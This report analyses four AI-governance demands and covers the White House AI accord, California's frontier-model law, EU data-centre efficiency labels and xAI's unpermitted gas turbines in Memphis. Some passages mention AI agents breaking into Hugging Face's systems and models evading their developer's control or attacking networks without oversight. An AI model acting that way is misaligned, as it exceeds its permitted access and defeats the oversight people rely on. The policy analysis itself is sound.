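# Four policy demands for reducing AI risk: data-centre environmental standards, independent evaluators, whistleblower protection and risk disclosure before release

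## The four demands and what makes a demand enforceable

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2025, much of the debate about it has focused on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without being told to, or escape its developer's control. The data centres that train and run the models also draw complaints about electricity, water and air. Campaigners, employees and legislators have proposed many measures, of which four recur: environmental standards for data centres, independent evaluators, legal protection for whistleblowers, and public disclosure of a model's risks before its release.

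### The four demands

A large data centre runs day and night, draws power from the public grid or on-site generators, and often needs water for cooling. Its neighbours breathe the exhaust and share the grid, while most of its customers live elsewhere. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined a protest outside Anthropic's office in 2025, listed the environmental impact of energy-intensive data centres among her reasons. An environmental standard would at least require the operator to measure its energy and water use, report the figures to a public authority, and keep its consumption or emissions under a fixed limit.

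The demand for independent evaluators responds to a conflict of interest. Developers run much of the safety testing on their own models, so the company with the most to lose from a bad result also designs the test and reads the score. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that developers testing their own models has been a repeated worry. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or examines a developer's safety practices and reports what it finds. To be truly independent, it needs real access, the freedom to publish its findings (including what it could not check), and some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome answer. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing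 AI models.

Employees often learn of a danger long before any outsider could, but they may risk their careers and shares, and breach confidentiality agreements, if they report it. Current and former staff of AI companies made this complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. At a minimum, a whistleblower law would have to forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making a report, and void any contract term that stops a worker from going to the authorities.

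The timing of a risk disclosure matters as much as its content. People can start misusing a model as soon as it is public, so a warning a month later is of little use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most capable models, states in its opening findings that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks, their own accounts of how they identify and limit severe risks, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. At minimum, the demand requires a document, published before outsiders can use the model, that states which dangers the developer tested for, what the tests showed and what safeguards followed, with a penalty for false statements.

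### Requests that bind nobody

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. The San Francisco Standard reported that on the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei to discuss the technology's potential dangers, and that he meant to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. He also had three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives. Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not responded publicly.

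Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second hunger strike days later outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi's published appeal asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. It did not request a meeting. Trazzi ended his fast on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, while Sheremet and Reichstadter continued theirs.

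A critic of the strike objected, in an online exchange with Trazzi, that the condition would almost certainly never be met. The other companies would not all agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so the statement would be useful only as a signal of DeepMind's position, not as a commitment. The critic suggested asking the companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Trazzi replied that it was reasonable for Hassabis to make the statement, and pointed to the three interviews he had given to journalists within 24 hours. Another participant thought the request was strong because DeepMind could agree to it while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign would gain a publicity victory. The critic and the defenders were largely talking about different things, since a conditional statement might well have been worth having as publicity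 and still have left DeepMind free to carry on as before.

Governments also make non-binding requests. The executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Donald Trump signed in June 2026 "encourages" developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, but the word "encourages" matters more than the shorter period, because a developer that grants no access at all has not broken the order. The California Legislature included both a requirement and a request in a single section of its law. A developer "shall" publish a report on each new model and can be in breach if it does not. It is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice,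 so it cannot be in breach for failing to make them.

### What a meeting at the White House produced

Reichstadter wanted a conversation with one chief executive. A year later the heads of much of the industry met President Trump, and the outcome gives a fair idea of what a high-level meeting can produce. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the title does not refer to a future machine smarter than humans. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft,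 Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

The six promised what the document calls four layers of controls and auditing. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets them out at some length:

- Each company will run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how far its behaviour matches what the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into technical systems.
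- An internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports of both and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. As written, the agreement meets much of the second demand, and it carries the names of six executives who compete hard with one another.

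No court can enforce the Accord, however, because it is voluntary, has no statutory basis and attaches no consequence to a breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" is Trump's own description. The Accord does state that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as finished work. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether, arguing in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

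The signatories went further on 3 December 2026, when they met Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates. They would form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) called the deadlines firm. The White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes, is softer in places. It says each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The dates are still an improvement, because anyone can tell when a company has missed one, which isn't possible with an open-ended promise. The news site Semafor judged that the meeting added heft to the agreement, in a passage that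 Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces.

### Five questions for any measure

A demand is enforceable when someone other than the company can establish that the company has failed, and can make the failure cost something. Whether a given measure meets that description depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
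3. What evidence must they produce?
4. Who checks the evidence?
5. What follows a failure?

A weak answer to any one of these questions can undermine strong answers to the rest. A large fine has little effect if nobody sees the evidence that would justify it, and even a thorough inspection achieves little when nobody acts on the report.

The fourth question depends on the difference between an evaluation and an audit, which public debate tends to blur. An evaluation measures what a model can do, or how well a developer's safety practices work. An audit checks whether the developer has done what a law, or its own safety framework, requires. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a recent evaluation in which METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, assessed whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. That assessment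 did not test whether Anthropic had complied with a rule. An auditor would start from a written commitment, such as running a certain test before every release, and look for proof that the test took place. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore pass every audit even if its model alarms every evaluator, and a company can fail an audit for breaking its own rules in developing a model that turns out to be harmless.

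The Accord is a useful first case for these questions. It is a promise by six companies, not including Microsoft or Amazon, and is not legally binding. It outlines clearly what the companies must do but is vague about how much, since it calls for "robust" controls and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies provide evidence mainly through reports to their own board committees, and the published commitments do not require them to make auditors' findings public.

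Business Standard points out that the Accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company therefore picks and pays its own auditor. The wording "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose which kind of check it gets. Under the December timetable, auditors come in a month before the minimum standards are due, so for January at least they have no common standard to audit against. The consequences of failure are bad publicity and possibly a meeting with the task force.

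State law offers one way to make such a promise enforceable. California requires the largest developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if they do not. A signatory that wrote its promise to use an external auditor into its framework would be legally as well as morally bound by it for as long as the clause stayed there. It could later remove the clause if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

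### Whom the law covers, and which harms count

A definition usually answers the first question, and the definitions in the California Legislature's law include numbers. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on later ones, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model.

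A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, even if they have not released a product. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it is a rough guide to danger because a model's capabilities do not depend on its developer's revenue. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

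Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in the statute than in conversation. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

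- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so ten thousand small, separate frauds could cost more than $1 billion in total and still fall outside it.

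When the duties apply also depends on the definition of "deploy". In the California text, it means making a model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company's internal use of a model, often months before any release, is therefore not deployment under the statute, although it is usually called "internal deployment" elsewhere. Internal use matters because an AI system can evade its developer's control, or break into someone else's network, without reaching a customer.

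This definition does not mention environmental harm. Exhaust from a data centre's generators could make more than 50 people seriously ill and still not count as a catastrophic risk, because the generators would have caused the harm, not the model. Clean power and modest water use also do not make it any harder for a model to evade its developer's control. Loss of control over AI and environmental damage are different risks, and a measure against one does not reduce the other merely because both involve the same companies.

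The first demand therefore needs a separate justification, based on its effects on local air, water supplies, the load on the grid and greenhouse gas emissions. Some campaigners hope that environmental rules will also slow the development of AI. A halt on construction might do so for a time, but an efficiency standard could speed it up, because a data centre that wastes less electricity can run more computation on the same supply.

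## European Union efficiency reporting, labels and minimum standards for data centres

The European Union is moving towards an efficiency standard of this kind in three steps. Operators report their energy and water use to a European database, part of that information is used to produce a public label, and a later law may set a minimum that data centres must meet. In early November 2026, only the reporting duty was in force. The EU regulates the risks of AI models under separate rules, and its data-centre measures apply equally to a building used to train a frontier model and one used to store company email.

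### The reporting duty

The Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and covers every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, a hundredth of the 50 MW threshold in New York's pause on large data centres. The site's operator must report, even if someone else owns the building or the servers, and must file a separate report for each site.

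The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025, reports have been due on 15 May each year and cover the preceding calendar year. Each report contains 24 indicators. They include the site's total energy use (fuel as well electricity), the energy supplied by back-up generators, the energy used by the computing equipment, water intake, the renewable energy bought or generated, and the waste heat supplied to users outside the site. Operators also report their server capacity and how hot the year was at their location.

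The regulation is weak on verification and enforcement. Operators measure their own consumption and must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which an inspector could check. But the regulation requires no outside audit, and none of its six articles sets a penalty for an operator that fails to report. Enforcement is left to the member states.

### Power usage effectiveness and the other ratios

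The Commission calculates four ratios from the reports. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which compares the energy entering the whole site with the energy that reaches the computers.

| Measure | Calculation | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment | Lower; 1.0 is the theoretical best |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water taken in, in cubic metres ÷ energy used by computing equipment, in MWh | Lower |
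| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Heat reused outside the site ÷ total energy | Higher |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | Higher; 1.0 means all of it |

If a site's computing equipment draws a constant 100 MW, the whole site draws 136 MW at a PUE of 1.36 and 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2. The power beyond the first 100 MW goes mostly to cooling and losses in the power supply. The lower PUE saves 16 MW, or about 140 GWh a year, which is nearly 12% of what the site would use at the higher PUE.

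The possible savings shrink as the ratio approaches 1.0. At a ratio of 1.2, computing uses five-sixths of the electricity, so even a perfect cooling system could save at most a sixth.

The same site's computers use 876,000 MWh a year. At a water ratio (WUE) of 0.1, the site takes in 87,600 cubic metres of water a year, and at 1.0 it takes in ten times as much.

### What PUE misses

PUE doesn't measure how much electricity a data centre uses, so a site that draws 600 MW can have a better PUE than one that draws 6 MW. Total use across the EU can also rise even if the average PUE improves. EU data centres used about 68 TWh of electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects 114 TWh by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the label rules, *Commission Delegated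 Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), estimates that the average PUE in Europe is 1.6 and that the best current technology could bring it to 1.2, a saving of 25%. Applied to all the electricity used in 2024, that would save 17 TWh, little more than a third of the expected growth of 46 TWh.

If the operator uses the saving for more computing, a site with a 136 MW grid connection can run about 113 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.2, up from 100 MW at 1.36. The efficiency gain would then make no difference to the grid or the neighbours. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the EU aims to triple data-centre capacity, and the new measures are a way to make that growth more efficient.

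A site also has the same PUE whether its electricity comes from coal or wind. The renewable energy factor is meant to account for the source, but it counts guarantees of origin, which certify that a quantity of renewable electricity was generated somewhere. An operator can buy them separately from the electricity it uses. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) objects that a site running on coal or gas at night can present itself as green if it buys enough certificates over the year.

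The Commission loosened the rules on certificates while revising the label. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the March draft required certificates to come from the data centre's own electricity market zone, but the revised draft of 2 July accepts them from any connected zone. The basic indicator does not require the renewable power to be generated when the data centre is using electricity. The label separately shows a second indicator, for certificates from new plants, which has a time requirement and is therefore more useful for assessing carbon emissions.

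The third gap is that PUE does not measure how efficiently servers use energy. All the energy that reaches a server counts as well spent, even if the server is idle or ten years old. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft label for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment.

The omission can make an improvement look like a decline. If an operator replaces its servers with models that do the same work on 75 MW instead of 100 MW, and cooling and other overheads stay at 20 MW, the site's total power use falls from 120 MW to 95 MW, but its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.27. In practice the new servers would also need less cooling, so PUE would rise less. Still, an operator judged on PUE alone has little reason to buy better servers. The Commission already collects figures on server capacity that could support a measure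 of computing per unit of energy, although capacity doesn't show how much useful work the servers do.

### The first reports and the missing operators

The European Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU. It released an analysis of the 2024 reports in July 2025 and keeps an online dashboard of the aggregated figures, according to its overview page on data centres.

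The regulation weights its averages by energy use, so large sites dominate them. If one site draws 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and another draws 18 MW at 1.8, their simple average is 1.5 but their weighted average is 1.28. The weighted figure better describes how efficiently the electricity is used, while the simple one is closer to what a typical building achieves. The March draft's estimate of 1.6 covers the whole sector, including sites that may never have filed a report. If efficient operators also report more diligently, as seems likely, an average drawn from the database will make the sector look more efficient than it is.

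No more than about a third of operators reported, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*. IO+ says roughly 770 facilities must report under the existing rules, but that seems too few. A Reuters report in the Irish Times put the EU's data-centre capacity at 12 GW in 2025, and 770 sites would have to average more than 15 MW each to account for it. The Commission classes anything above 10 MW as "very large", and the reporting duty starts at 500 kW.

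770 is more plausibly the number of sites that filed. If those were a third of the sites covered, the total would be about 2,300, with an average capacity of around 5 MW, and some 1,500 sites would have failed to report. This is a rough estimate. The sites that didn't report could well account for less than two-thirds of the electricity, because a small operator is more likely to overlook a filing deadline than a large cloud company.

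The gaps seem to have limited what the Commission could say. Its March 2026 draft, written 18 months after the first deadline, still had bracketed letters in place of the figures for the sector's total electricity use and its share of water consumption. When the Commission presented the final label in September, it relied on the International Energy Agency's estimate of 68 TWh.

### The label and its legal status

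The label grades two of the ratios, PUE and WUE, from A to G. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), part of the March draft, give class A to a PUE of 1.15 or less, B up to 1.25, C up to 1.35 and G above 1.9. The site in the worked example above would move from D to B. For water, class A is 0.1 cubic metres per MWh or less, and class G is more than 1.0.

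The label also shows where the electricity comes from, whether the operator's purchases support new clean generation, whether the site offers services to the grid, and whether it is ready to pass on its waste heat.

The Commission had planned to adopt the label with a wider technology package on 3 June 2026. It missed the date because, as officials told Reuters, it was still debating questions such as how to treat data centres that run on nuclear power. The July draft settled that question by adding a low-emission energy factor, which counts nuclear as well as renewable energy. It also made several technical changes:

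- Operators must count all fresh water, including river water and groundwater, where the earlier rules singled out drinking water.
- They may deduct the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature, so reusing heat no longer worsens their PUE.
- They must measure the computers' energy at the rack, the frame that holds the servers, instead of further upstream.

Linklaters expects the change in measurement to improve PUE values. It should make them more accurate, but it will also tend to raise them, because losses in the cables between the old meter and the rack will now count as overhead.

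The European Commission adopted and published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September 2026. Before it can take effect, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object. They can extend this period by another two months, but they cannot amend the text. Counted from the day of adoption, the period runs to 21 November, or to 21 January 2027 with the extension. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the regulation as under scrutiny on 9 November. If neither institution objects, the regulation takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

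The label sets no minimum standard, so a data centre rated G can keep operating as before. Any pressure to improve will have to come from those who use the grades. Linklaters expects public buyers and providers of green finance to do so, and the Commission plans to rely on the grades in later laws, including its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has warned that a poor grade could affect operators' borrowing terms, according to ServerNews' *Брюссель наконец запустит систему оценки экоустойчивости дата-центров Евросоюза*.

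If grades begin to affect the cost of borrowing, operators will have a stronger reason to report flattering figures. Legal 500 notes that operators cannot challenge a grade once the database has issued it, but the grade depends on data they supplied. Member states get time to check the submissions before the labels appear. The first review of the scheme, due by the end of 2028, may consider certification or auditing of the data, which suggests that checks will be limited until then.

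### The dispute over site-level data

The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites, but it exempts anything the law protects as a trade or business secret and gives the public only aggregated data from the European database. The Commission's 2024 regulation then made every figure for an individual site confidential, and classed these figures in advance as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and to environmental information. The Commission therefore already has a ground for refusing a resident who asks how much water a nearby data centre uses. Even national averages for a type or size of data centre are published only if the category contains at least three sites.

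ServerNews mentions reports from April 2026 that the largest cloud companies persuaded the EU to treat environmental indicators as trade secrets. Its account is second-hand but fits the text of the regulation.

Operators have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents space and power to customers who own the servers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes confidentiality as one of the main difficulties of the reporting scheme, particularly when a colocation operator has to collect data from its customers. A competitor might also be able to infer from a site's electricity use how much of the building is occupied. Secrecy about water use is harder to justify when the water comes from a river or aquifer that other people depend on.

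The new regulation lifts the confidentiality only for what appears on the label. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) reports that the label omits a site's total electricity consumption. A neighbour will be able to learn that a data centre has a B for energy, but not whether it draws 5 MW or 500 MW, because the total cannot be calculated from a ratio. The Commission and the member state concerned have the full figures, so a government can still use them to plan its grid, but residents, journalists and local campaigners cannot check how it uses them.

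### Whether the label grades the building or the weather

A data centre in a cold country can cool its computers with outside air for much of the year, while one in a hot country needs machinery that uses electricity, water or both. The trade association CCIA Europe complains that the EU's rating scheme applies the same criteria to Finland and southern Spain (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). It adds that the scheme's two grades conflict, because an operator can often improve its water grade only by choosing cooling that uses more energy.

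Marasco, a vice-president of the data-centre operator nLighten, takes the objection further in *EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start* (2026). He argues that the label mixes the quality of the building with things the operator does not control, including how heavily customers use their servers. A half-empty data centre still has to run much of its cooling and power equipment, which worsens its PUE. He would rate each building under a standard test condition, as regulators test cars on a fixed driving cycle. He also wants the label to include a category for local water scarcity, because using a litre of water matters more in southern Spain than in Glasgow.

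The Commission's answer is a document that will accompany every label. Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) says it will explain how PUE depends on climate, how both ratios vary with a site's size and age, and why an operator may have to trade one against the other. Operators will also have to state how their water use relates to local water stress. The Commission intends the label mainly for comparing data centres in the same region or with similar characteristics. CCIA Europe points out that none of this changes the grade. A bank or public buyer in a hurry will probably read only the grade.

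The Commission could adjust the grade for climate, since operators already report their cooling degree days, a standard measure of how much cooling the local weather calls for. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the label. An adjusted grade would be fairer to an engineer in Seville, but the unadjusted grade is a better guide to how much electricity a site uses beyond its computing, which the grid has to supply whatever the reason. For a new data centre, location is part of the design, so a label that favours cooler places gives investors useful information. Operators of existing buildings cannot move them, so they have a stronger case for an adjustment.

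The complaint about water is stronger because a saved cubic metre, unlike a saved kilowatt-hour, is worth far more in some river basins than in others, and a uniform scale gives the same credit everywhere. Separate energy and water grades at least let readers see the trade-off between them. The 2028 review may consider combining the indicators into a single score, which would hide that trade-off.

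### Minimum standards

On 3 June 2026 the Commission announced in a non-binding policy roadmap that it would develop minimum performance standards for new and existing data centres. The roadmap provided only for a "needs assessment" by 2027, but the Commission has since opened a public consultation, which runs from 21 September to 14 December 2026, and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. Its supporting study may not be finished by then. According to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, the study began at the end of January 2026 and will take about 24 months, which would end it in early 2028.

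The main choices are still open. Mondaq reports that the consultation covers which indicators the standards should use, whether they should apply to existing buildings or only to new and renovated ones, and whether the Commission should include rules on carbon neutrality. IO+ lists detailed thresholds, including a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030, and for new ones a PUE below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of operation. It also lists a water limit of 0.4 cubic metres per MWh and entirely renewable energy. IO+ expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but that is the date planned for the proposal. Since the indicators are still undecided, these thresholds are best treated as options under discussion.

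If the thresholds became law, they would mainly affect the worst performers. A site with a PUE of 1.36 would already meet the limit of 1.5 for existing sites, while one at the estimated European average of 1.6 would have to cut its overhead by a sixth, from 60 MW to 50 MW for every 100 MW of computing. Retrofitting cooling equipment in an old building is expensive, so operators care a great deal about whether the rules cover existing sites and how long they would have to comply.

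Some member states already have binding rules. According to Mondaq, Germany has minimum performance standards for new data centres, and the Commission lists the German Energy Efficiency Act among the laws it used to prepare the label. In the Netherlands, a new data centre must have a PUE of 1.2 or less, IO+ reports. The site in the worked example, with a PUE of 1.36, would exceed that limit, but under the EU label it would be rated D and could keep operating.

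## Air permits for the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centres

US law on air pollution is much stronger on paper than the EU's data-centre label. A company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution, and a court can fine it for every day it operates without one. But Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX took over in early 2026, has powered two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, with dozens of gas turbines that had no air permit. An efficiency standard would not have limited the turbines' exhaust.

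### From 16 turbines to 69

The first data centre, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed against xAI in April 2026, 16 turbines were powering the site by August 2024, and xAI had switched them on without applying for a permit. By the end of March 2025 the site had 35 turbines, with a capacity of 421 MW.

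In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, gave notice that it would sue. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that a flight over the site on 15 June found 26 turbines still there, three of them new, with almost the same total output, despite claims that half were being removed. xAI eventually removed 20 turbines and obtained a permit from Shelby County for 15. In December 2025 the county's air board voted 6–1 to dismiss an appeal by the NAACP and another group as moot, meaning that it saw no dispute left to decide. The only source for this vote is an anonymous wiki page, *Primary documents*.

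By then xAI was using the same method across the state line in Mississippi. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, about a mile from the second data centre, Colossus 2, which runs the chatbot Grok. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven without an air permit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 18, at least nine of them running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
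| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| July 2026 | 57 | Emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator |
| October 2026 | 69 | Press report on the lawsuit |

The first three counts come from the NAACP's court filings. The fourth comes from Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. Reuters obtained the emails through a public records request, found two more turbines at another site, and noted that xAI had publicly acknowledged only 27. The last figure comes from Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

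In August 2025, MZX Tech applied for a permit for a separate, permanent plant on the same land. Mississippi approved the permit in March 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing, allowing 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW. The permit covers none of the turbines already running. In November the state regulator heard two days of testimony against its decision and upheld it, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*. The company had said in August that the permanent plant would replace the unpermitted turbines, a change that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

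### What the Clean Air Act requires

The Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes a plan, which becomes enforceable in federal court once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it. Under Mississippi's plan, almost any new "stationary source" of regulated pollution, however small, needs a construction permit.

A source that could emit 250 US tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year counts as "major" and needs a more demanding permit. The operator must model how the exhaust will spread and show that the plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of federal air standards. It must also monitor the effect on the air and meet an emission limit based on the best available control technology, which the regulator sets case by case. The public can comment before the regulator decides. Additional rules apply to any source that could emit 10 tons a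 year of a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde.

The thresholds apply to what a plant could emit, so an operator cannot avoid them just by saying it will run its turbines sparingly. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines on site in early 2026 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold, and 19 tons of formaldehyde.

### The mobile and temporary exemptions

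On 25 July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it considered the turbines "allowed" without permits. Four days later the regulator agreed in a two-paragraph letter, calling the turbines "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would be on site for less than 12 months.

Mississippi exempts mobile sources but does not define them in its rules, so the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses the federal definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A turbine on a parked trailer is not a vehicle. It is not a nonroad engine either, because that category excludes any engine subject to the federal standards for new stationary sources, which cover gas turbines of this size. The smallest model in the main fleet is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than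 200,000 pounds. xAI put the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas pipes, water lines and transformers.

The second ground is weaker. Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary sources. Its rules provide for a permit that covers temporary facilities at several sites, which would be pointless if such facilities needed no permit. An exemption based on time would also let a company avoid ever applying by replacing its trailers every 11 months. In this case, when the 12 months ran out, the regulator let some of the turbines stay for another five because the permanent plant was late.

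The EPA has taken both sides in the dispute over the turbines. In January 2026 it published new standards for gas turbines, which said that a turbine mounted on a vehicle or trailer for portability can still count as stationary. Nearly two weeks later, the journalist Evan Simon filmed the Southaven turbines with a thermal drone camera and found them still running (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). But in July the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, backed a Justice Department motion to end the NAACP's lawsuit, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

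The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that the January rule appeared to contradict the government's position in court. The two are just about compatible, because the motion mainly concerned who may sue. But the Justice Department also defended Mississippi's decision that no permit was necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rule.

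### Emissions on paper and pollution in the air

The permits show how much the missing controls affect emissions. The table below compares the plaintiffs' estimates of the most that the turbines without permits could emit in a year with the legal limits for the turbines that have permits.

| Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides, US tons a year | Tons per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, 35 without permits | 421 MW | More than 2,000 | More than 4.7 |
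| Memphis, 15 with a permit | About 195 MW | 87 | 0.45 |
| Southaven, 27 without permits | 495 MW | About 1,700 | 3.4 |
| Southaven, 41 with a permit | 1,200 MW | 423 | 0.35 |

At both sites, the permit allows about a tenth as much pollution per megawatt. The main reason is selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that can remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Of the 33 turbines in Southaven in April 2026, only the 14 smallest had it. The six turbines xAI had added since early March raised the possible total by 775 tons, or about 129 tons each, twice the average of the first 27.

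Estimates for the Southaven plant range from 1,700 tons to more than 5,000, largely because the number of turbines kept changing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported the higher figure, the NAACP's later estimate, in October. Nicholas Mailloux, an air-quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison quoted in IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*, said that roughly half the plant alone would rank among the 25 gas plants in the country that emit the most nitrogen oxides.

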